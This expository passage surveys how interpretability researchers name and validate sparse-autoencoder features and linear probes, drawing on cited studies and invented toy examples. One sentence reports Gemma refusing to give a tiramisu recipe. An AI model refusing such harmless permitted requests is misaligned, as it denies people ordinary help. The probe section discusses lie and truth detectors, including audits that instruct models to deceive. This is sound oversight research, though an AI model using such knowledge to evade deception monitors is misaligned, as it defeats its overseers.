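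A label can describe the texts that activate a feature or the feature's effect on what the model writes next. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce words about war. "Business competition" and "war" are both accurate labels, but a reader needs both to see that the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

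Two methods label a feature by its effect on the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for each word, then lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. The second amplifies the feature on sample texts and lists the words whose scores change most. An explainer then turns either list into a label.

They also used two tests. For the input test, a language model wrote some sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and others that shouldn't. The label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of generated text and had to pick the one produced with the feature amplified. Labels based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and labels based on output did better on the output test, often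 by large margins. Combining the evidence usually gave the best results on both. Joining the separate descriptions worked better than having a model summarise them into one.

Whether to name a feature for what activates it or for its effect on the model's output depends on how the name will be used. Someone searching transcripts needs to know what activates the feature, while someone steering the model needs to know what amplifying it does. For some features, only one of these is simple to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but no simple pattern describes the texts that activate it.

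### Old words and new words

An everyday word such as "guilt" is easy to understand and search for, but readers will assume that the feature has the other properties of guilt. A name taken from the procedure used to find the feature avoids this. For instance, "L2-N10941" is neuron 10,941 in layer 2 of a particular model. This name is precise, but it doesn't describe what the neuron does, and it's useless for comparing models.

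Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend new words, or neologisms, because they expect models' concepts to differ from ours even where the two seem to match. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activity was a fairly good indicator of whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They also want the new words to be specific enough to be informative, general enough to reuse, and easy to combine with ordinary language.

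They tested the idea by adding a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained only the new word's embedding (the list of numbers the model starts from when it reads the word), using pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

In the length experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma never met the length requirements on the test questions when the request used "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word.

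In the diversity experiment, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even in 100 tries. Using a new word, trained as a request for a different answer, made the guesses much more varied.

Both experiments taught a human concept to a model, whereas interpretability researchers mostly need to learn the model's concepts. A third experiment tried this by training a word, "good_M", on the answers that Gemma rated highest and lowest. When asked for "extremely good_M" answers, Gemma wrote ones that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". In one of the latter, it refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. This fits with Gemma often giving refusals its lowest ratings, which is a small discovery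 about the model's own standard.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if a long description in old words is always possible, because the description would be too clumsy to use. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one couldn't easily form words like "houseboat". This is their reply to the objection that old words must be enough, since people can only learn what a new word means through them.

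Later work gives each side some support. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering or very short ones. They asked Gemma what each word meant, had another model condense its replies into a description, and put the description into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. The descriptions closed 83%, and the first one-word synonym Gemma offered closed only 25%. A description in existing words therefore worked nearly as well as the new word, but a one-word synonym usually didn't. All seven concepts started out as instructions in plain English, so the result is weak evidence about concepts that English has no word for.

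Existing words can also mean something different to a model than to people. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word trained on single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a plain request for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse style. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that a model asked about a new word sometimes invents more words, which don't help a human reader.

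*Concept Tokens* (2026) took the opposite approach and trained a new word using only definitions written in existing words. This word could increase or reduce the behaviour it stood for, so in that case the existing words contained enough information. The new word was useful mainly because it was compact. Putting all the definitions in the prompt sometimes had a stronger effect, but made the model worse at following its other instructions.

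A new word is most useful for naming a feature when the closest everyday word would mislead people, as "sentiment" might. The new word still needs a description in familiar words, and nobody could learn a new word for each of 16,384 features.

### How much a name can claim

A first name should claim no more than researchers have shown. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that is present in a network from information the network uses. They also distinguish showing that a component matters from showing its causal role, and knowing the roles of components from knowing how they form an organised mechanism. They expect researchers to revisit these distinctions in any order, but for naming it helps to treat them as a series of steps, each allowing a stronger name.

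This table takes item 4312 up the ladder, using invented results.

| What researchers have shown | Invented result | Strongest name allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Item 4312 is active on 95% of plural nouns and 2% of singular ones | "Active on plural nouns" |
| The model uses it | Removing it at the subject changes "are" to "is" in 80 of 100 sentences; removing a random direction of the same size does so in 3 | "Plural-noun feature that affects verbs" |
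| It has a particular causal role | In "The key to the cabinet", adding it at "key" changes "is" to "are", but adding it at "cabinet" doesn't | "Plural marker for nouns" |
| It belongs to an organised mechanism | Blocking one attention head stops a change at "key" from affecting the verb, and restoring the head's output brings the effect back | "Number input to the subject–verb agreement circuit" |

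Removing the item shows that the verb depends on it, but this fits two explanations. The item might mark a noun as plural for later components to use, or it might just push the model towards "are". If it just pushed the model towards "are", adding it at "cabinet", right before the verb, should also produce "are". It doesn't, so the better explanation is that the item marks a noun as plural.

Hu and colleagues use songbirds to show why removing a part isn't enough to establish what it does. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The silencing had disturbed other regions that receive signals from it, so the loss of song didn't show that the region produces song.

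Their example of organisation comes from mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Together, the results suggest that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which the researchers would have missed if they had silenced only one half.

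### "Knowledge neurons"

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced a name that claimed too much. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each neuron they calculated an attribution score:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron is set to a fraction α of that activation. The integral adds up the changes in P as the activation goes from zero to normal. They kept the neurons that scored high for most phrasings of a fact and called them knowledge neurons.

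The researchers selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the researchers had selected the neurons for nearly the same effect they then tested. The selection formula, as written, equals P(w̄) − P(0), the amount by which the probability falls when the neuron is set to zero. The small number of neurons was also partly the researchers' choice, because they had adjusted a threshold until the average was between two and five.

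Other evidence was more independent. The neurons were much more active on web texts that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, than on texts that mentioned only the first. Editing the weights attached to them made a new answer the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none for random neurons. Dai and colleagues called the studies preliminary and noted that they had tested only fill-in-the-blank prompts with one-word answers. Their results support the name "neurons that affect factual answers", but "knowledge neuron" suggests that the neurons store the fact, which is a claim about their causal role.

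*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. The method found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", about as neatly as it had found neurons for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one. This suggests that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. In the grammar tests, suppressing such neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's final choices.

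Niu and colleagues also tested a related method that edits a model's weights. After an edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue that a change in knowledge should carry over to synonyms, and prefer to say that this part of the network stores "token expression patterns". The toothache result is evidence against the idea that the fact was stored only at the edited location. It doesn't rule out stored knowledge on its own, since the model might store the same fact in several places.

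Dai and colleagues selected neurons on the assumption that different phrasings of a fact share the same ones. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Knowledge Localization*. In the model LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts failed the test with all three methods they tried. The neurons for those facts depended on how the question was phrased, so "query neurons" would have been a better name.

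*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the original method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found largely the same neurons for nearly all of 20 prompts. Setting the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas it should have fallen if those neurons stored the answer. Balogh concludes that they route information that comes from elsewhere. This was one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the same is true of BERT. The name "routing" also implies a role, and Balogh describes the routing program as diagnostic rather than causal. Removing the neuron that best indicates which route is active makes almost no difference.

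The original name, "knowledge neurons", is still in use. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) looks for stored facts in SAE features rather than neurons, and *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses the method of Dai and colleagues to find "know-bias neurons".

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, chose a more modest name for a similar finding. Their "entity cells" are neurons that respond consistently to one person or place across different prompts, and the paper describes these neurons as access points to facts. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, reversing and tripling the activation of the Obama neuron (L2-N10941, mentioned above) cut a normalised score for recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of 200 such neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. Different spellings of Obama's name also mostly led to the same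 neuron, which fits "entity" better than "word". The causal evidence was weaker in the six other models, so for now the name is best supported in Qwen2.5-7B.

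## Testing whether a label fits

The detection score in the standard pipeline measures how well a label predicts where a feature is active in more text of the same kind. A label can score well and still fail on other kinds of text, fit many other features equally well, or mislead someone who uses it to steer the model. Researchers have separate tests for these problems, and each kind of failure calls for a different revision.

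### The same meaning in another script

People will expect a feature labelled "political leaders" to respond to political leaders in any language the model can read. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts text from one alphabet to the other, so both versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning.

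Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian spellings, and had native speakers check a paraphrase of each. The model was Gemma-3-27B, and the labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. A feature entered the test if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and if its label described a topic rather than a surface pattern. Karne then counted how often the feature was inactive on other versions of the same sentence. These are the miss rates at four depths in the model:

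| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53 the features missed 30.1% of the Serbian sentences on average, about four times the English rate. At layer 16 the ratio was only 1.4. The ratio grew mainly because the English rate halved with depth, while the Serbian rate rose by less than half.

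Karne treats the gap between languages as an upper bound, because only features active on English and Russian were tested. The gap between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem, since neither Serbian version was used to choose the features. At layer 53, the features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Karne suspects that the model was trained on too little Serbian Cyrillic, which fits the order of the miss rates but hasn't been tested.

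Some of the misses may be less serious than they look. Karne read the activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss. Karne also didn't check whether a more general feature was active instead.

It is better to qualify the label "Olympic athletes" than to narrow it to "Olympic athletes in English", because on average the features were still active on about two-thirds of the Cyrillic sentences. Qualifying a label means keeping it and attaching a condition, in this case the languages tested and the miss rate in each. Narrowing suits a feature that is almost never active outside one language.

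A label can also be wrong about what kind of thing the feature detects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a test for this. A language model writes passages that contain the feature's suspected surface pattern but no reasoning, and rewrites passages of real reasoning in different words. If a "reasoning" feature is active on a recipe that contains "therefore" but inactive on a proof that avoids the word, the feature detects the wording, and its label should be "therefore".

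### One label for many features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined the labels that experts had written by hand for 722 features in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns".

McCann measured how far a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. Picking out one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. If n features share a label, someone who has read the label still needs log₂ n bits. The average over all the features is

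remaining bits = Σ (n/N) log₂ n

with one term for each label. Suppose there are eight features, four of them labelled "plural nouns" and the other four with labels of their own. Picking one of eight takes 3 bits. The shared label leaves 2 bits to find in half the cases and the unique labels leave none, so the average remainder is 1 bit and the labels supply the other 2.

Identifying one of the 722 features takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. The labels supply 6.65 of those bits, or 70%, which leaves 2.85. On average, a reader who knows the label is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). The label "plural nouns", which 101 features share, accounts for (101/722) × log₂ 101 ≈ 0.93 bits, about a third of the remainder.

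Two of McCann's counts are doubtful. The two models contributed 470 and 277 features, for a total of 747. Removing the one duplicate McCann mentions would leave 746, not 722. McCann also writes that the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers, but the accompanying table counts combinations of layer and component, so there may be fewer layers. The other totals fit 722. For instance, the eleven labels with at least ten features each add up to the 291 features McCann reports.

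The 82% is not an estimate for a whole dictionary, because most of the common labels concern singular and plural, and features from such a narrow area will share labels more often. McCann also left out the notes that the experts had attached to 70 features, such as "algebra contexts", which would have distinguished some of them. On the other hand, "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels despite meaning nearly the same thing. McCann expects features to share automatic labels even more often but hasn't measured this.

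One objection is that a label may be meant to name a kind rather than a single feature. The word "oak" applies to many trees, and nobody considers that a defect. A feature already has a number to identify it, so its label doesn't need to be unique. McCann partly accepts this, noting that a model may have good reason to represent the same concept in several layers.

Whether "plural nouns" is a good name for a kind depends on what differences it hides. McCann proposes a discrimination score that would help researchers find those differences. For each feature, a researcher picks as neighbours the features most often active on the same texts. The researcher then finds pairs of texts, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only a neighbour. A language model reads the label and judges which text is more likely to activate the original feature.

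Suppose feature 4312 in the toy model is active on plural nouns in ordinary prose, and feature 907 on plural nouns in algebra. With the label "plural nouns", the judge can only guess between "keys" and "vectors", and scores about 0.5. The label needs to be "plural nouns in prose" for the judge to choose correctly. If no texts separate two features, they can share a label for what activates them, although their effects may differ. McCann hasn't run this test, which with eight neighbours and four pairs for each would take roughly 32 times as much compute as ordinary detection scoring.

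McCann's alternative, which takes less work, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This is a poor answer to the objection, because it would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101 even if all 101 features were perfect examples of the kind.

The objection therefore holds for labels that people use to sort and search features, but not for claims about how a model works. A researcher who writes that a model uses "the plural-noun feature" to choose between "is" and "are" needs to give the feature's number.

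### Random networks and random features

A high detection score is weak evidence that a model has learned a concept if features from an untrained model score just as well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested for this in the Pythia language models. They replaced the models' parameters with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and ran the usual labelling pipeline. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the same word looked different every time.

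They scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing, the test with highlighted words. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In smaller models, the random networks scored worse relative to the trained ones.

Random networks can do this well because they still turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find features for single words. One such feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions". The explainer described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but the correct label would have been "the word 'Stark'".

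Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different words. The spread increased with depth in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Some features in the trained networks had both a wide spread and a good score, so a high score is more impressive for a feature active on many different words.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the model. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder stayed at or near its random starting values. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder contains the features' directions.

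The labels scored 0.88 when the SAE's directions were kept near their random starting values, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. The best of the random versions also came close to the ordinary SAE on two other tests. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting a concept, such as sentiment, from a single feature. It scored 0.73 against 0.72 at causal editing, where the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language Parisians speak.

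These results are less damaging to labels than they first appear. The SAE whose labels scored 0.88 had a normally trained encoder, and a label describes when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Its feature directions could also change during training, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, each could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The ordinary SAEs were also significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on concept prediction and causal editing.

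Still, tightening the similarity limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered those two scores only slightly, so the scores are poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues also answer the objection that SAE features may be meaningful only in groups. When they used five features at once to predict a concept, the ordinary SAEs outperformed the best random version by only 3 to 8%. Even if the objection were right, it would do little to support the labels, because people label features one at a time.

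Other researchers have found tests that distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own dimensions, without an SAE. In three models, average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 after training and 0.60 to 0.68 with random parameters. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues matched features in image models to attributes people had marked in the images. They then changed one attribute at a time, such as a bird's belly from plain to striped, and checked whether the matched features responded. Of the measures they evaluated, only theirs reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores for a random GPT-2, but the random model's features did not reappear when the researchers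 retrained the SAE from a different starting point.

Another check, which takes fewer resources, is to score the same SAE at several stages of its training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) did this and found that some standard scores got worse as training went on.

The controls give reason to doubt that a good score means the model has learned the concept. They don't show that a particular label is false. "The word 'Stark'", for example, is an accurate label for a feature in a random network. Heap and colleagues limit their own claim in the same way.

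*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) shows how a control can change a name. The researchers used an SAE to detect the changes that fine-tuning on example answers makes inside a model, and the effect was 15.9 standard deviations from ordinary variation between training runs. When they replaced the SAE's directions with random ones, it was 16.4. They decided not to call the effect an "SAE signature" because it didn't depend on anything the SAE had learned. They tried only one set of random directions, but that was enough to show that the trained SAE wasn't necessary.

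### How much the score depends on the pipeline

Researchers can also apply Regnault's test for thermometers to label scores by scoring the same features twice with slightly different versions of the pipeline. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs trained on the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time: the source of the texts, the random sample of passages, the explainer, or the wording of the label.

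The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and around 0 if the scores reshuffle completely. They counted values below 0.5 as poor agreement.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
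| Source of the texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Random sample from one source | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection scores vary little with a label's wording but a lot with which passages the pipeline samples. Fuzzing scores are unreliable even when only the wording changes.

The source of the texts is a special case, because a feature may really be easier to describe on Wikipedia text than on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between two general collections of web text, and drawing a different random sample from one collection should make no difference.

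Average scores can hide how much the ranking of individual features varies between samples. The mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text sources, but the ten features with the highest detection scores on one random sample overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. Anyone who labels a whole dictionary and then studies the "best" features is therefore largely studying features that scored well by chance.

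The choice of texts also affects comparisons between SAE designs. For detection on Apertus, the source of the texts accounted for 50% of the variation in scores, while the design of the SAE accounted for 11%, its highest share on any measure. If a design scores better on a single sample, the improvement may therefore come from the sample rather than the design.

Correlations can also be low because the features in a set are all about equally easy to label, which leaves few lasting differences to detect. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer and one layer of each model, so the exact figures may not hold for other scorers or layers.

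If a label scores poorly on one sample, the researcher should score it again on several samples before changing it, because scores can differ between samples. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest a minimum intraclass correlation of 0.5, along with top-ranked features that overlap at least twice as much as chance. They also want papers to report the text source, how the passages were chosen, the number of samples and the explainer. Comparing labels can't replace rescoring, because explainers wrote similar labels even when the scores varied a lot.

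### Whether the feature has the effect its label suggests

The tests so far mostly concern what activates a feature. Only an intervention can show whether the label also predicts the effect of amplifying or removing the feature.

A label that describes what activates a feature sometimes also describes what the feature does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that plans a car's movements from images. The researchers edited the images to turn a green light red, or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which SAE features responded. They then amplified those features without editing the images. Features that had responded more strongly to the red light also tended to make the model brake harder, and the same was true for stop signs and pedestrians. A label such as "red light" would therefore be a good guide to both what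 activates these features and how they affect the model's braking.

In language models, a feature often activates on one kind of text and promotes another. For example, a feature labeled "business competition" promotes words about war. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score and an output score. Amplifying features with high input scores and low output scores had little useful effect on the text. Features with low input scores and high output scores steered the model better and produced more fluent text.

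Whether a label fits can also depend on the strength of the intervention. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tests features at a range of strengths. One feature was most active in passages where a model outputs a statement that it is an AI, which supports the label "AI self-disclaimer". But amplifying the feature strongly produced text of a different form. The label describes the feature within its usual range but is unreliable beyond it.

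A failed intervention isn't always evidence against the label. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that features chosen by their labels steered a model better than earlier work had reported, and that adding a separate test of their effects made little difference. The automated judge in an existing benchmark had sometimes given a score of zero even though the label fully matched the topic that steering brought out. The paper also describes steering as a form of controlled damage. If an intervention is strong enough to make the model write nonsense, the result is weak evidence of what the feature normally does.

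The same labels can score differently on input and output tests. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), labels from a model trained to write them averaged 77.5 on an input test and 69.0 on an output test, across 100 features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. A researcher needs both scores, though the gap between them means little because the tests may not be equally hard.

*From Input to Output* (2026) uses labels of the form "responds to X and promotes Y", which cover both the input and the effect. An automated agent scores several aspects of each label separately and uses the pattern of failures to decide which part to rewrite. If a label predicts the activating texts but not the effect, the first half can stay.

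### Choosing a revision

Before revising a label, it helps to know whether the problem lies in the label or the feature. Kim and colleagues had experts sort features for this purpose. If the activating passages share a spelling pattern or context that the label omits, a new label can fix the problem. If the passages have nothing in common, no label will fit. If two features divide one concept with no clear boundary between them (a form of feature splitting), the remedy is to retrain the SAE.

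The table applies this to the toy model's item 4312, with invented results.

| What the test shows | Revision | What happens to "plural nouns" |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is almost never active on plural nouns outside English | Narrow | "English plural nouns" |
| It is active in Serbian too, but misses more cases | Qualify | "Plural nouns", with the miss rate in each language |
| It is active on any word that ends in "s", including "bus" | Rename | "Words ending in 's'" |
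| A neighbouring feature with the same label is active on different texts | Qualify | "Plural nouns in prose" |
| No text separates it from features with the same label, and their effects match | Keep as the name of a kind | "A plural-noun feature", with its number |
| The label fits random features equally well | Withdraw | No label, and no claim that the model learned the concept |
| The score changes from one sample to the next | Qualify the score | "Plural nouns", with the range of scores over several samples |
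| It is active on plural nouns, but amplifying it makes the model write about crowds | Rename | "Responds to plural nouns, promotes words about crowds" |
| The activating passages have nothing in common | Withdraw | No label |

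## When a probe's name says more than the probe detects

Researchers name an SAE feature after finding it, but a probe takes its name from a concept, such as "lie", that they pick before collecting any training examples. What the probe responds to depends on those examples and may not be what the name suggests.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This working definition is sensible but leaves out lies that the model wasn't told to tell. The researchers therefore also tested their probes on types of lie missing from the training data.

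### What else a probe might be detecting

The probe in the toy model distinguishes singular subjects from plural ones. If every plural subject in its training sentences ends in "s" and no singular subject does, a detector of final "s" would score just as well. "Plural subject" and "ends in s" are equally good names for the probe until someone tests it on "children" and "bus".

The problem is harder to fix for truth probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) list properties that such a probe might detect instead, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "believed by most Westerners". Researchers can only train on statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed. One dataset included the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If the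 labels contain popular errors, a probe for common belief will score better than a probe for truth.

A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found that probes could detect corrupted context in chains of arithmetic almost perfectly, but the probes' readings did not help predict whether the final answer was correct. Such a probe could fairly be called a "corrupted-context probe" but not a "failure probe".

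In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested the link between a toxicity probe's score and the output of Gemma-2-2B. They traced which features contributed to the score and which contributed to the model's next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token. Removing those that contributed only to the token always changed the token but lowered the score only to 101.8.

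The design partly creates this separation, because each set leaves out the features that both outputs depend on. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared features, the score fell to 36.5 and the token changed in 38% of cases. So some of what the toxicity probe detects does affect the output. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed the token in a quarter of cases.

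### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe can learn a task largely by itself. The activations at a word usually identify that word, so a probe could memorise that "keys" is plural and "cabinet" is singular even if the model had no representation of grammatical number.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In a control task, each word gets a random answer that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model can't have learned these answers, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang then define

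selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For the toy model, a researcher could toss a coin for each noun and train probes to predict the result. Suppose a simple probe scores 96% on singular and plural but only 61% on the coin tosses, while a larger probe scores 98% and 95%. The simple probe has a selectivity of 35 points and the larger one only 3. The larger probe could have scored nearly as well by memorising every noun, so its higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the model.

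Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern when they probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

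Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the answers, but doesn't prove that it did. High selectivity doesn't rule out that the probe detects a correlated property instead of the one it is named after. For example, a simple probe that detected a final "s" would do well on plurals and badly on randomly assigned labels, so it would have high selectivity even if it were wrongly named a plural probe.

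### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) define a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that a test is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures that attribute. Researchers ask about construct validity when they have no other measure of the attribute good enough to check the test against.

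In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Calling the test a measure of "anxiety proneness" is a bigger claim, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Further studies find that the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how much painful electric shocks impair thinking (0.55). The scores hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

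Cronbach and Meehl also describe how people can come to trust a test more than the standard they first checked it against. Psychologists accepted the Binet intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would keep the score and ask what had misled the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to how people came to trust thermometers more than touch. That happened because different observers got the same readings, and because other regularities became clearer, such as the melting points of substances.

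A probe could become more accurate than its training labels in the same way, but showing this would require similar evidence. When a "truth" probe's output differs from a label, the label may be wrong, or the probe may be detecting common opinion. High accuracy on the other labels is consistent with both explanations.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed two checks. In a convergent check, measurements of one trait by different methods should agree. In a discriminant check, measurements of different traits should not agree too closely, even when made by the same method.

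Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study that failed both. Schoolchildren had rated one another's character and taken a word-association test. Their ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with the word-association measure of honesty. The ratings seem to have depended more on the rating method than on the trait being rated.

The checks also apply to probes if the "method" includes the kind of text used for training. Suppose a researcher trains probes for truth, for the model's confidence in its answer and for common opinion. Each is trained once on encyclopedia text and once on dialogue, and the researcher runs all six probes on the same new statements. The correlations in this table are invented.

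| Probe trained on encyclopedia text | With the probe of the same name trained on dialogue | With "truth" (encyclopedia) | With "confidence" (encyclopedia) | With "common opinion" (encyclopedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Truth" | 0.45 | – | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| "Confidence" | 0.70 | 0.20 | – | 0.25 |
| "Common opinion" | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.25 | – |

The "confidence" probe passes both checks. The "truth" probe agrees much more closely with the "common opinion" probe than with the other "truth" probe, so at least one of the names is probably wrong. To find out which, the researcher needs statements where truth and common opinion differ, such as popular myths. If the "truth" probe classifies 80 out of 100 myths as true, it should be renamed "common opinion".

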